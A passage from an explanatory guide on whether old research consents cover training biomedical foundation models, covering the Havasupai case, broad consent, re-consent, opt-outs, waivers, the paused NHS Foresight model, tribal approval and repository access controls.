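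The tribe found out in March 2003, when Carletta Tilousi, one of its leaders, attended a graduate student's presentation. According to the *Plaintiffs-Appellants' Opening Brief* (2008), the student admitted that he did not have tribal members' consent to study evolution and migration with their blood. The Arizona Board of Regents, which governs the state's universities, hired a lawyer, Stephen Hart, to investigate. The plaintiffs had first offered to settle for $45,000 each, but after Hart's report they raised their demand to $10 million. Tilousi and about fifty others sued in February 2004, and the tribe sued separately the next month. The individual plaintiffs' claims included lack of informed consent, fraud, emotional distress and negligence.

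The courts spent most of the next five years on procedure. A federal judge dismissed the federal claims in 2005 and returned the rest to state court. In 2007 the state trial court ruled for the Regents because the plaintiffs' notices of claim, which Arizona requires before anyone sues a public body, did not include enough facts to justify the sums demanded. The Arizona Court of Appeals overturned that ruling in November 2008 in *Havasupai Tribe of the Havasupai Reservation v. Arizona Board of Regents* (Johnsen, 2008), and the Arizona Supreme Court declined to review the decision in April 2009.

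The two sides settled in April 2010. In a joint press release, the Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents (2010) announced that the Regents and the university had apologised and would return the blood samples and compensate 41 plaintiffs. The university would help the tribe seek outside money for a clinic and a high school, and tribal members could apply for scholarships at three state universities. Bloomberg Law's *Settlement Agreement Ends 20-Year Case Over Disputed Use of Tribal Blood Samples* (2010) put the payment at $700,000, or about $17,000 per plaintiff if shared equally. Phoenix New Times' *Havasupai Tribe Win Nice Settlement From ASU In Scandalous Blood-Sample Case* reported that the university also agreed to hand over data from the studies.

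Because the case ended in a settlement, no court decided whether the form covered the later studies. The case is therefore weak as a legal precedent, but it is still a useful warning about relying on the text alone. Stanford Law School's commentary describes a signed form as evidence of what the parties agreed to, not the agreement itself. It also concedes that if outsiders can't rely on the text, they will find it much harder to tell whether a sample may go into a given study. A modelling team with hundreds of cohorts has little hope of reconstructing what somebody told volunteers in 1992, but it can at least ask the original investigators, and any tribe or community that took part, whether anyone gave assurances that the form leaves out. It should also check tribal law, because the Common Rule does not override tribal requirements for further disclosure.

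### Broad consent under the Common Rule

The Havasupai form was broad in its wording, but the donors did not know that they were giving broad consent. The 2018 revision of the Common Rule created a way of asking for it openly. The provision, section 46.116(d), covers only the storage, maintenance and later research use of identifiable information or samples that somebody collected for another study or for a purpose other than research, such as medical care. Investigators who rely on it must give each person:

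- the foreseeable risks and expected benefits, the extent of confidentiality, and a statement that taking part is voluntary and that they may stop without penalty
- when appropriate, a statement about commercial profit and about whole-genome sequencing
- a general description of the types of research, detailed enough that a reasonable person would expect the consent to permit the research that follows
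- a description of the information or samples, whether sharing might occur, and the types of institutions or researchers that might use them
- the period of storage and use, which may be indefinite
- a warning that they will not hear about specific studies, some of which they might have refused, unless the investigators plan to tell them
- a warning that they may not receive medically relevant results, unless they certainly will
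- contacts for questions and for reporting harm.

For training, the description of the research matters most. "Research on any disease, including computer models built from many people's data" would probably satisfy a reasonable person who later learned that the data had trained a biomedical foundation model, but "Genetic studies of heart disease" would not. The rule doesn't apply this standard to Lorraine's 2008 form, but it is a sensible test for old forms too, because it is based on what a participant would have expected rather than what a lawyer could extract from the wording.

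Few institutions have adopted the broad consent provision. Maloy and Bass (2020) explain in *Understanding Broad Consent* that its use is narrow and that ethics boards may drop or change elements of ordinary consent but not of broad consent. Institutions also have a reason not to ask for broad consent, because they can lose the option of a waiver by asking. If a person refuses, an ethics board may not later waive consent for research on that person's identifiable data.

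An institution that asks for broad consent has to track every consent and refusal, including the scope of each consent, for the rest of people's lives. HHS's advisory committee expected that hospital systems without fully connected records would be unable to do this. It thought broad consent would mainly suit biobanks and studies that add the request to their own forms. According to the University of Oregon's *Broad Consent*, the university's ethics board decided not to adopt broad consent for now, citing the tracking burden and the availability of easier routes. *Broad-scale informed consent* surveyed US research institutions and found that adoption of wider consent policies was uneven, and that a notable number of institutions had policies only for de-identified samples.

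De-identification is the easiest of these routes. The HHS committee pointed out that an institution may remove the identifiers from a person's data and use the data for research even if that person refused broad consent. Many biobanks were using forms they called "broad" long before the revision, so volunteers in an old cohort with that label may have received none of the information the federal provision now requires.

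### Whether anyone can consent to unknown uses

People disagree about whether broad consent is really consent, even when the form meets every federal requirement. Its defenders argue that people can make an informed choice to trust a system. Someone who appoints a trustee doesn't know which investments the trustee will make, but can know who will decide, under what rules and how to end the arrangement. A biobank volunteer can know the same things about the board that approves studies. Some participants do think this way. In one study that *Research participants' perceptions and views on consent for biobank research* reviews, 85.9% accepted that regional ethics committees would decide how to use their blood. The agencies that wrote the revised Common Rule also argued that broad consent at least gives people a chance to refuse, whereas research under a waiver of consent can proceed without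 their knowledge.

The best reply to the defenders is that consent to a system of governance depends on how good the governance is. A volunteer who accepted it assumed that somebody would examine each later use, but with a foundation model, a board may examine only the training. Extending the board's powers to the weights would restore the defenders' argument, but a team that plans to publish its weights can't offer this. The comparison with waivers is even weaker, because institutions can de-identify the data of people who refused.

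Critics say that consent to unknown uses is not informed, because a person cannot weigh risks and aims that nobody has described. *Analysis of compliance and language use in broad informed consent forms* summarises the objection as a lack of adequate detail about future research, its risks and how institutions will manage the data. *Genes, cells, and biobanks* argues that "there's still a consent problem" and that public acceptance of broad consent does not mean people prefer it.

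The defenders' strongest answer is that people can be ignorant of the details without being misled. Someone who is told plainly that the uses are unknown, and agrees, has understood something true about the arrangement. Specific consent has gaps too, since nobody who joins a study knows what it will find or who will use the findings. This argument seems right, but it applies only to consents that were candid about the uncertainty, so it doesn't cover Lorraine, whose form described one disease.

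A third objection is to the use itself, which people may oppose even if the governance is sound and no participant is harmed. De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Public's Reservations about Broad Consent and Study-By-Study Consent*, call these concerns "non-welfare interests", meaning moral, cultural or religious concerns about research rather than worries about privacy or other risks to the donor. The Havasupai case closely fits this description. According to the joint press release, part of the tribe's complaint was that the studies conflicted with its cultural beliefs and identity. Drabiak-Syed (2016), in *Lessons from Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona State University Board of Regents*, argues that ethics review should treat harms to groups, cultures and dignity as real risks of research.

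In January 2026 the New York Times reported that researchers had obtained DNA sequences that children and families gave to a federal study of adolescent brain development, and had used them to publish "race science" claims about intelligence. Lauren Hammer Breslow and Vanessa Smith discuss the report in the Petrie-Flom Center's *It's Time to Safeguard Genomic Data*, where they argue that repositories should check each request against the original consent and the risk of foreseeable harm.

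The strongest reply to the moral objection is that nobody should have a veto over knowledge. Researchers could have contradicted the same Havasupai tradition by studying migration into the Americas with other people's blood. If every donor could exclude any topic, the remaining data would also over-represent people with few objections. These points show that donors can't expect to control what science discovers, but they don't justify using these donors' blood to discover it, which is what the Havasupai complained about.

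An ordinary biobank can let donors exclude topics they object to on moral grounds, because it reviews requests one at a time. This is harder for a model builder, because a model learns about topics such as ancestry and mental illness whether or not anyone intends to study them. The team would have to either leave out data from donors who set such limits, or apply the limits to every later use of the weights and find a way to enforce them.

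### What participants tell researchers

Surveys can help a reviewer judge what an ordinary participant would have expected, though they can't settle the philosophical question. De Vries and colleagues surveyed 1,599 people from a nationally representative US panel in June 2014. They described a fictional biobank with broad consent, which they called blanket consent, and explained that a committee would review every study for social benefit and privacy protection. About 68% of respondents were willing to donate on these terms, according to Michigan State University's *What's happening with your donated specimen*. The researchers then showed each respondent five consent policies and asked which were unacceptable and which was worst.

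| Policy | Unacceptable | Worst of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Broad consent | 44% | 38% |
| Broad consent with a warning that some research may raise moral concerns | 28% | 4% |
| Broad consent with information on current projects and a right to withdraw | 29% | 6% |
| Broad consent with a list of topics that donors may exclude | 35% | 7% |
| Separate consent for each study | 43% | 45% |

People disliked both extremes and found the compromises tolerable. A third of those willing to donate under broad consent still called the policy unacceptable, so willingness to take part is poor evidence that people approve of the terms.

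An even larger US experiment seems to point the other way. The eMERGE Network, a group of health systems that study genomics and medical records, invited 82,328 patients at 11 systems to take a survey, and 13,000 completed it. The researchers randomly gave each respondent one of three scenarios. The most restrictive let donors choose among types of research and controlled who could see the data. The second kept the controls on access but used broad consent, and the most open combined broad consent with open sharing. The researchers expected more people to agree to the most restrictive version, but willingness was about the same in all three, at 66% overall.

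The results are compatible because the two surveys asked different things. In the eMERGE experiment, each person saw a single offer and accepted or declined it. De Vries and colleagues let people compare offers, and many then preferred limits. An old consent form is like the eMERGE scenarios because Lorraine could only sign it or go home. Her signature shows that she accepted the offer, but very little about which terms she would have chosen. The eMERGE respondents may also have been unusually cooperative, because only 16% of those eligible completed the survey. People who identified as Black, had less education or income, or trusted researchers less were more reluctant, according to *Studying the impact of translational genomic research*. The average hides their reluctance, and they come from some of the groups that are most important for models to represent.

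None of these scenarios involved training an AI model. Of the seven contested uses in the 2014 survey, the closest to AI training was developing patents and profits for companies. If that use were possible, 55% of respondents would still donate, according to Live Science's *Most Americans Say They Would Donate Tissue to Research*, 13 percentage points fewer than under broad consent without details. An earlier survey of 683 Michigan residents by Tomlinson, Kaplowitz and Faulkner also found that naming contested uses reduced willingness, though more than 85% remained willing. Companies supply money and computing to several of the partnerships that now pool federal data, so if an old form doesn't mention profit, a reviewer should treat that as a gap.

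Recent surveys from other countries show that many people support donation, but some set conditions on it. *Cancer Patients and Caregivers Back Biobank Research but Still Want Paper Consent* (2026) reports that most of the 965 people surveyed in Türkiye favoured broad consent but still wanted written documentation of their permission. This is a difficulty for old collections whose records can no longer be matched to a consent form. *Biobanking knowledge and donation willingness among musculoskeletal patients in England* reports that 73% of patients with muscle and joint conditions would give blood for research, but only 66% agreed to the use of their clinical information. So a team can't assume that someone willing to give a sample would also let it be linked to their health record. *Willingness to donate biosamples to a national biobank in Israel* reports that 52% of adults were willing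 to donate samples, and 84.6% of those would also allow a link to their medical records.

High figures also need caution. In *Attitudes of blood and plasma donors towards biobanking for longitudinal health research*, 99% of 409 donors said they would let a biobank use what was left of their donations, although 73% had not heard of a biobank or were not sure whether they had. The donors already give blood to strangers, and they answered minutes after reading a definition. Their answers show goodwill towards research, but it would be a stretch to treat them as an informed view of foundation models.

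More generally, stated willingness can help a reviewer apply the reasonable-person test by showing which terms tend to surprise people, but it can't supply a missing permission. If 90% of heart patients today would accept training, Lorraine might be among the other 10%, and even if she isn't, nobody has asked her. Stated willingness is also weak evidence of what people do when faced with an actual form. *Patient Perspectives About Decisions to Share Medical Data and Biospecimens for Research* came closer to testing this by having patients record their sharing choices on forms that varied at random in their detail and in whether patients had to opt in or opt out. Of 1,800 eligible patients, 1,246 finished recording their choices, so almost a third left no usable choice.

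### Sorting a consent

A reviewer can combine all this in a short procedure:

1. Write down the training plan, including who will hold the data, which tasks the model is for, who will receive the weights and whether a company is involved.
2. Look in the form, and in any assurances that the investigators or the community remember, for a promise that the plan would break. If there is one, the consent excludes training.
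3. If there is none, ask whether a reasonable person who had read the form and heard the explanation would have expected this kind of research by this kind of user. If so, the consent covers training.
4. Treat every other consent as unclear.

Checking first whether training would break a promise keeps a team from letting a broad phrase in one paragraph override a restriction in another. The wording of the Havasupai form alone would allow training, but the spoken explanation would rule it out. A team can't rely on an unclear consent, but it may still ask the participant again or ask an ethics board to waive consent. If the consent excludes training, a waiver would break a promise, even where the law allows it, so only the participant should be able to release the team from it.

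Suppose a team plans to train a general biomedical model in a secure research environment and share the weights only with approved researchers, some of them at companies. The first cohort's form has this clause: "We may share your coded samples and health information with researchers at universities, government agencies and companies for future studies of any disease. We will not contact you about each study." This covers the plan because it includes companies, allows a wide range of studies, and makes clear that participants will not hear about each one. If the team later decided to publish the weights for anyone to download, it would be unclear whether the consent covered this, because the clause allows sharing with researchers for studies of disease and a public model would have other users.

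The second cohort's clause is "We will use your blood only for this study of asthma and destroy it when the study ends. Nobody outside the study team will receive it." This excludes training. The reviewer should read the clause as covering genome files as well as blood, because few volunteers would have distinguished between them. If these genomes are already in a repository, the reviewer should tell the repository and the hospital, since one of them has probably made a mistake.

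Lorraine's clause is "We will use your blood for research on heart disease. You may leave the study at any time." It contains no "only" and no promise against sharing, so it doesn't plainly forbid the plan. But a reasonable person in 2008 would not have expected a model that covers every disease or that companies can use, so the consent is unclear. If the team limited the plan to a heart-disease model for the university's own researchers, the clause would probably cover it. Even then, the reviewer would need to find out whether the nurse who explained the form told Lorraine the hospital would delete her data if she left.

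## What to do when the consent falls short

Suppose Lorraine's heart study enrolled 10,000 people, and all of them signed the same unclear clause. The team can leave their data out, ask them for consent again, give them continuing control over their permission, notify them and let them refuse, or ask an ethics board to waive consent. Generally, the less say the volunteers have, the more records the team keeps. If a community took part as a group, the team may also need its approval.

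### Leaving the data out

To leave a cohort out, the team removes it before training starts, along with any copies in linked or converted files, and records the reason. No law prevents this, and no board has to approve it. The university's funder may still require it to share the data, but that doesn't oblige anyone to train on them.

Excluding older cohorts weakens the science. A new study would need eighteen years to match the follow-up in Lorraine's cohort. If the team drops every cohort with an old consent form, the model will learn mostly from people who enrolled recently and have had less time to fall ill. Exclusion also protects volunteers without consulting them, and some would have been glad to help.

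A partial exclusion is often better. The team could train its general model without the heart cohort, then train a separate copy further on the cohort's data for heart research inside the university, which Lorraine's clause probably covers. The team would have to keep that copy apart, because the cohort's data would have influenced its weights.

### Asking again

The hospital has to write to the volunteers, because only it holds the list that matches codes to names. An ethics board must approve the letter and the new consent form before the hospital sends them. The form must meet the Common Rule's ordinary requirements for informed consent, including a short opening summary of what a reasonable person would want to know before deciding. For a foundation model, that means who will hold the data, who will receive the weights, whether companies are involved, and what the hospital can't undo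 after training. If the team also wants identifiable hospital records, it usually needs a signed HIPAA authorisation. The team excludes the data of anyone who doesn't reply.

Suppose the hospital can reach 6,000 of the 10,000 people in the cohort, since the others have moved or died. If 70% of those 6,000 reply and 90% of the replies are yes, the team keeps 3,780 records and loses 6,220. Only 420 of the lost records belong to people who refused, and the other 5,800 belong to people who never answered or never got the letter.

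The people who drop out are rarely a random sample. Suppose 2,000 of the volunteers belong to a minority group that the hospital has served badly. If the hospital reaches 40% of them, half of those reply, and 80% of those who reply agree, only 320 remain. The group's share of the cohort falls from 20% to about 8.5%, even though most of its members who replied said yes.

Published consent rates vary with how well a study has kept in touch with its participants. Stegmayr and Asplund (2002) wrote to people in northern Sweden whose blood had been stored for more than a decade, and 93% agreed to genetic research on it. Ludman and colleagues (*Glad You Asked*, 2010) asked 1,340 members of a long-running Seattle study of ageing for new consent before sending their data to dbGaP, and 86% agreed. If 86% of the 6,000 people Lorraine's hospital can reach also agreed, it would keep 5,160 of them, but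 it would still have no answer from the other 4,000.

Results are worse where no such relationship exists. Kho and colleagues (2009) reviewed 17 studies that asked patients for permission to use their medical records, and about 67% of the patients consented. Those who consented often differed from those who didn't in age, income or health. The differences had no consistent direction across studies, so a team can't correct for the bias with a standard adjustment.

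Canada's stroke registry, which Tu and colleagues described in 2004, shows how relying on consent can skew data. Nurses asked patients in hospital for consent, and in the first phase 39% of eligible patients joined. Of these, 6.9% died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of those who didn't join, because the sickest patients were the hardest to ask. A model trained on the consenting patients would have badly underestimated the risk of dying in hospital after a stroke. The registry spent about half a million Canadian dollars on consent in two years.

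### Moving to dynamic consent

A hospital that plans to write to everyone anyway could offer dynamic consent instead of a single new form. Under the Common Rule, each new permission has to meet the same standard as any other consent. The hospital also has to record which permission was in force on which date.

This suits a model that a team retrains regularly. Before each run, the team would check the current permissions and include data only from people who accept that kind of training. Lorraine could allow a heart model one year and refuse a general one the next, but her refusal would affect only later runs, because removing her data from a finished model is much harder.

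Moving an old cohort to dynamic consent costs more than starting with it. The CHRIS study, which follows more than 13,000 adults in the Italian Alps, has used dynamic consent since it began recruiting in 2011, so its volunteers joined with an account. Lorraine's hospital would have to find its volunteers first, and would lose the same people it would lose in an ordinary re-consent. It would then have to run the website, verify identities and answer questions for decades. Volunteers who lack reliable internet access or tire of requests would gradually drop out of the active group. The hospital could reduce this loss by offering paper and telephone options and by letting people give one answer to cover future requests.

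### Notifying people and letting them refuse

Under an opt-out, the hospital tells people about the plan, gives them a deadline and an easy way to refuse, and uses the records of everyone who has not refused by then. If 3% of the 10,000 people in the cohort refuse, 9,700 records remain.

That figure makes the method look better than it is. If the hospital can reach only 6,000 people, 4,000 of the 9,700 never had a chance to object. Silence also doesn't show agreement. In the re-consent exercise, 420 people refused when a form required an answer, but the opt-out recorded only 300 refusals. If the whole cohort objected at the same rate as the people who replied, 1,000 people would be against the plan, and the opt-out would have missed 700 of them. A stricter version uses only the records of people who received the notice and did not object.

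| Route | Records kept | Volunteers who said yes | Volunteers in the set who received no notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the data out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask again | 3,780 | 3,780 | 0 |
| Opt-out, only people reached | 5,700 | 0 | 0 |
| Opt-out, whole cohort | 9,700 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Waiver without notice | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

A refusal rate of 3% is plausible but on the low side. A little over 5% of patients in England have registered the national opt-out from uses of their health records beyond their own care. In Australia, about 10% of people opted out of the national electronic record before the government created one for everyone else. Publicity strongly affects the rate. More than a million people in England opted out during a public row over GP records in summer 2021.

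In the United States, an opt-out does not count as consent under the Common Rule. If the data are identifiable, the team needs a waiver or an exemption, and the opt-out notice is either a courtesy or a condition set by the ethics board. If the data are coded, the law may not require notice. Some volunteers will find an opt-out inadequate anyway. Ludman and colleagues interviewed people who had agreed to share their data, and 40% called an opt-out unacceptable.

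In June 2025 the Advisory Group for Data, which advises NHS England on requests for patient data, considered a study of deaths among former professional footballers that would not ask for consent. The panel did not yet support the application (NHS England, 2025). It suggested that no data should move until a leaflet had gone out and the players had had a chance to opt out. It also wanted any update of the leaflet to explain at what point in the analysis opting out would become impossible. A letter to Lorraine should likewise give the start of the training run as the date when opting out becomes impossible.

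### Seeking a waiver

A waiver lets research on identifiable data go ahead without consent. Under the Common Rule, an ethics board may grant one only if it finds that all of these conditions hold:

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk to the participants.
2. The team could not practicably carry out the research without the waiver.
3. If the research uses identifiable private information or samples, the team could not practicably carry it out without using them in identifiable form.
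4. The waiver will not adversely affect the participants' rights and welfare.
5. Whenever appropriate, the participants or their legal representatives will receive additional pertinent information after taking part.

Minimal risk means that harm is no more likely or severe than what people encounter in daily life or routine examinations. Training inside a secure environment could meet this condition. Publishing the weights makes the condition harder to meet, because an outsider might recover some of the records that the model memorised.

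The second condition is about whether the research is practicable, so it isn't enough that asking people would be tedious or expensive. The team's best evidence is the 4,000 people nobody can find and the bias their absence would cause. A sceptical board member could say that a general model will train well without this one cohort, and the team might reply that the same argument would remove every cohort in turn. Both points are reasonable, so a sensible board would ask what this cohort adds. If it holds most of the training set's older women with heart disease, the case for a waiver is good. If it is one of forty similar cohorts, the team should leave it out or ask its members for consent.

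Many applications fail the third condition because training rarely needs names. If coded genomes are enough, the board should refuse a waiver for the identifiable version. The team may not need a waiver for the coded version, because research on coded data often falls outside the rule. The waiver mainly matters when a team must link records from several hospitals by name or date of birth, or needs clinical notes that are hard to strip of identifying details.

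Earlier promises to participants matter under the fourth condition. A board could reasonably find that a waiver respects Lorraine's rights, because her form is unclear, but not the rights of someone whom investigators promised a single use of their data.

Hospital records need a second decision under HIPAA. A board must find that the use poses no more than minimal risk to privacy. It must base that finding on adequate plans to protect the identifiers and destroy them as soon as the research allows, and on written assurances against improper reuse. The board must also find that the research could not practicably proceed without both the waiver and the records.

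A waiver costs little and avoids the bias that arises when some volunteers don't reply to a request for new consent, so a team will be tempted to try it first. But volunteers may lose trust in the hospital if they later learn from a newspaper how their data was used, when the hospital could have told them in a letter.

### Foresight

England has already seen that happen on a national scale. Foresight is a model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history. Its first version was trained on data from 1.5 million patients at a London hospital. University College London and King's College London built the national version inside NHS England's secure data environment, using de-identified records of about 57 million people. These records contained more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023, according to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*. The model was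 small. It had 243 million parameters and was trained in four days on eight graphics processors, according to Ellershaw's slides for a talk, *Foresight* (2025).

The eight datasets included records from general practitioners (GPs), which the NHS had started to collect in 2020 for COVID-19 purposes only. Nobody had asked the patients about AI. The universities announced the work on 7 May 2025, in King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025), and the GPs' representatives realised how the data had been used. On 29 May a joint committee of the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners asked NHS England to stop the processing and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. NHS England paused the project that day, and the pause became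 public in early June.

In Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*, David Wrigley of the BMA complained that GPs had not known about the training and could not tell whether the NHS had followed the right process. This mattered to GPs because they are legally responsible for their patients' records. Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the Royal College, said that patients need to trust that nobody uses their data "beyond what they've given permission for". The doctors did not argue that the model was useless or that anyone had leaked a record.

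The project's defenders had a serious case, because the researchers had gone through the approval process they were given. The health minister Merron (2025), in *Medical Records*, told Parliament that the NHS had an agreement with a consortium of universities for research on COVID-19 and heart disease. An independent panel reviewed that agreement repeatedly between 2020 and 2022. The agreement let an oversight committee, which included an NHS representative, approve individual projects. The committee approved Foresight under a title about patients' histories "across the COVID-19 pandemic", and the team tested how well Foresight predicted some 1,500 diseases in the month after infection and over the year 2023.

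The data and the trained model never left the secure environment, and Amazon Web Services and Databricks, which supplied the computing, could see neither. The team also argued that whole-population data let a model learn about minority groups and rare diseases that smaller datasets miss. Their argument is stronger because training Foresight only on people who answered a letter asking for new consent would have excluded many of these patients.

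The critics' case is mostly about purpose. Only one of the three aims on Ellershaw's slides concerns COVID-19. The others are to show that the NHS can train models on national data and to encourage debate about how it should use such data. According to NHS England's case study, the team also plans to expand beyond COVID-19 research. Predicting the after-effects of an infection is a COVID-19 purpose, but a model that learns more than 40,000 kinds of medical event can be used for nearly any medical purpose, so the COVID-19 restriction would last only as long as someone enforced it.

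In *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), the campaign group medConfidential also pointed out that neither the NHS's data advisers nor its panel of doctors had examined Foresight itself. Merron confirmed that individual projects did not go to the data advisers. When NHS England sent the advisers the consortium's other pending projects that June, medConfidential reported, they declined to support most of them. These refusals suggest that the consortium's committee had been asking easier questions, but they don't prove that the research was improper, since the projects eventually got through with better paperwork.

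The two sides also disagreed about whether the data were personal. According to DESIblitz, an NHS England spokesperson argued that the data were anonymised, so data protection law did not apply. medConfidential replied that replacing a name with a code leaves the rest of the record intact. The birth dates of a mother's three children are almost certainly a unique combination, so anyone who knows them could find her whole history. The ICO's guidance still treats data coded this way as personal.

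Patients had little chance to refuse. ZME Science reported that the project left out people who had told their GP not to share their records, but that this choice did not cover hospital visits, vaccinations or national registries. The separate national opt-out did not apply. If people in the data had opted out at the national rate, about three million of them had already objected to uses like this one, and at least their hospital records were used to train the model anyway.

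On this evidence, the researchers' defence is good on security, reasonable on procedure because the NHS had delegated the approvals, and weak on purpose and notice. NHS England could have put the proposal to the GPs and its own advisers before training. That would have taken a few months, much less time than the pause has lasted.

The regulator's view is hard to establish. In September 2025 the ICO partly refused a request for its correspondence with NHS England about the model (*IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025), and it does not seem to have published a report. According to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, the ICO decided that NHS England was legally responsible and accepted NHS England's assurance that this was a COVID-19 project. This account needs caution because medConfidential is a party to the dispute and is scathing about the researchers.

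The researchers published a preprint in August 2026. In a passage that medConfidential quotes, they explain that before the pause they had trained several versions and run first tests, but had not yet asked to take any results out of the secure environment. The project was still paused after the preprint came out, and medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) reports that nobody has submitted the project for fresh approval.

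The government has opened the pandemic GP data to wider research, but on terms that would not cover Foresight. According to NHS England's *GP Data for Consented Research service*, directions of February 2026 let approved studies receive the records of participants who gave explicit consent, or of people who lack capacity if someone consulted on their behalf thinks they would have wanted to take part. Digital Health's *Pandemic data to be accessed for non-Covid related research* (2025) reported that doctors' representatives were worried repurposing the data without asking patients would damage trust. Cathie Sudlow, a senior figure in the Foresight programme, welcomed the change as "honouring the consent" of volunteers in UK Biobank and similar studies.

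Sudlow is right about those volunteers, who agreed to have their records linked, with one exception. According to NHS England's *GPES Data for Consented Research Data Provision Notice* (2026), a patient's objection at the GP surgery blocks sharing even if the patient has explicitly consented to a study. An objection made years ago can therefore override recent consent to a specific study, so a study that relies on this route should tell its volunteers to check whether they have one on record.

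### What European law would have changed

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, does not cover the United Kingdom, but its rules would have given Foresight a clearer route. They permit secondary use of health data, meaning use beyond the patient's own care, to train and test algorithms, including AI systems. A team would not have to present a general model as pandemic research. Most of the rules on secondary use apply from March 2029, and those on genomic data from 2031.

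A team will apply to a public body in a member state for a permit, explain its purpose, and work on the data in a secure environment. Hospitals and other holders must supply the data. The regulation prohibits some purposes, including advertising and decisions that harm people, such as raising their insurance premiums. The public bodies must publish information about the permits they issue. With such a rule, GPs would not have had to learn about a model through a press release.

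The regulation does not require patients' consent for secondary use, but they can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can later reverse that choice. The opt-out covers secondary use as a whole, so the regulation does not guarantee patients a way to allow cancer research but refuse AI. Member states may override an opt-out for certain public-interest purposes, subject to safeguards. An opt-out does not affect permits that a public body has already issued, so if a person opts out after a team has its permit, their data may stay in the training data.

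This would have been a clear improvement for Foresight patients. One refusal would have covered both hospital and GP records, and an official outside the project would have judged its purpose. But an opt-out protects only people who know about it, and most patients will never read a register of permits. Americans have no equivalent, so Lorraine would have to refuse separately at every hospital that holds her records, if it offers her the choice.

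### Approval from a community

If the heart study had recruited some of its volunteers through a tribal clinic, the tribe's approval would be a group decision in addition to its members' individual decisions. Federally recognised tribes are governments and can regulate research on their land. An ethics board's waiver does not remove a tribe's requirements.

The team first asks the original investigators which tribes took part and on what terms. It then finds out whether the tribe has a research code or its own review board, as the Navajo Nation does, and presents the plan to that board or to the tribal council. If the council approves, it may set conditions in a written agreement, such as keeping the data on a tribal server or showing the tribe results before publication. The tribe's law sets the legal test. The agreement should also state which research the council has approved, since that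 was the dispute in the Havasupai case.

Asking a tribal council for consent often takes many months, since the council has other business and may want to hear from the tribe's members. The council can also refuse. In 2002 the Navajo Nation placed a moratorium on genetic research in its territory. A refusal leaves a gap in the training data that no statistical adjustment can fill, and the model may then work badly for that tribe's members. The tribe may still prefer this to the alternative, and it bears much of the resulting harm.

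Many Indigenous groups base their arguments on the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. The letters stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under these principles, the people described by the data should gain from its use and have the right to govern it, including data that others already hold. Researchers should explain how their use supports the community and take the community's own view of harm into account when they assess a project. The principles are meant to complement FAIR, the guideline that scientific data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A dataset can meet all of FAIR and still include people whose government objected to its use. CARE is not law, but a tribe can make it binding on a research team by writing it into a contract.

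NIH opened its All of Us programme to volunteers nationwide in 2018, before it had formally consulted tribal nations, and tribal leaders objected. NIH began consultations in 2019 and published its commitments in 2021. In the meantime it withheld the data of participants who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native. It agreed not to recruit on tribal land without the tribe's agreement and to keep tribal affiliations out of the data that researchers see. People who live elsewhere could still join on their own.

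An adult member of a tribe may want her genome in the training set when her council does not. One objection to letting the council decide is that it is her body, and researchers would not accept a veto over her choice from her employer or her church. Councils can also be wrong about what members want, and a large share of Native Americans live in cities, far from the tribal government that would decide for them.

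Defenders of tribal authority reply that the veto can keep researchers out but can't put anyone's genome into a study, because each person must still consent. A state legislature that bans a kind of research also overrides residents who would have volunteered, and few people think this violates their autonomy. A tribal member's decision to take part also affects relatives and other members of the tribe, who did not make that decision.

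The reply is convincing for research on tribal land or research that names the tribe, but weaker for a woman in Chicago who joins a national study by herself. For her, the compromise that All of Us reached seems about right. That compromise suits a foundation model less well than a table of results, because a genomic model can learn about ancestry without tribal labels. A team that relies on individual consent alone should at least bar users from adapting the model to infer tribal membership or origins.

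Most communities, such as Black Americans or people with a rare disease, have no government that can speak for them. A patient group or advisory board can advise a research team but can't consent for anyone. If Lorraine's study did recruit through a tribal clinic, the hospital should approach the tribal council before it sends its letters, because members who receive one may reasonably assume the council already knows.

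## Controlling who holds the pooled data

Once the team has established that it may use Lorraine's genome, the repository still has to decide whether to give the team access. NIH and UK Biobank both decide by reviewing an application and having the applicant's institution sign an agreement. Both have had trouble with approved users or with people who borrowed an approved user's login.

### The application, the committee and the agreement

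A researcher with a permanent senior post applies to NIH through dbGaP, listing the datasets and describing the planned research. A university official also signs the application, making the university answerable for its staff. Collaborators at other institutions have to apply separately. A committee of NIH employees then compares the plan with the data-use limitation on each dataset, but doesn't normally judge the quality of the science. If the hospital limited Lorraine's genome to heart disease research, the committee should approve a heart model and refuse a general one. The agreement forbids users to identify participants, pass the data on or use it for anything beyond the approved research, and requires them to report a breach within 24 hours.

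UK Biobank checks the institution, the researchers and the project before it grants access, according to a report its Oversight Committee wrote after a data breach (UK Biobank, 2026). The institution must have a record of health research and must not be in a country under UK, US or EU sanctions. Staff check each researcher's background. The project must be health research in the public interest, and the team must publish its findings. The institution then signs a non-negotiable three-year contract. Our Future Health, another British cohort, includes some of its volunteers on its access board. Our Future Health limits researchers to the data they need for their study, according to its *The 5 principles that keep our volunteers’ data safe*.

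That limit works poorly for foundation models, because their builders want as much data as possible and can't predict which parts will matter. UK Biobank loosened its own limit in 2016 and 2017, when it began to produce genetic data on a large scale. Before then, it released specific datasets to answer questions that researchers had stated in advance. Afterwards, it also released broad datasets for exploration. A committee can still ask a modelling team why it wants mental health questionnaires or location data, and refuse access if the team has no answer.

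All of this happens before the user has the data. What an approved user can do afterwards depends on how the repository gives access.

### Downloads

The oldest method is to let approved users download the files and work on their own computers. From then on, the repository relies on the contract. A careless user may keep the files after the project ends, or publish them by accident. Journals often require researchers to publish their analysis code, and the most common accident at UK Biobank is that some researchers upload participants' data with the code to public sites such as GitHub, where anyone can copy the data.

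A dishonest user can sell the files, hand them to someone the committee would have refused, or train a model without telling the committee. The repository can ban the user, but it can't get the data back.

### Secure research environments

In a secure research environment, the repository can keep a log of what users do and can end their access by closing an account.

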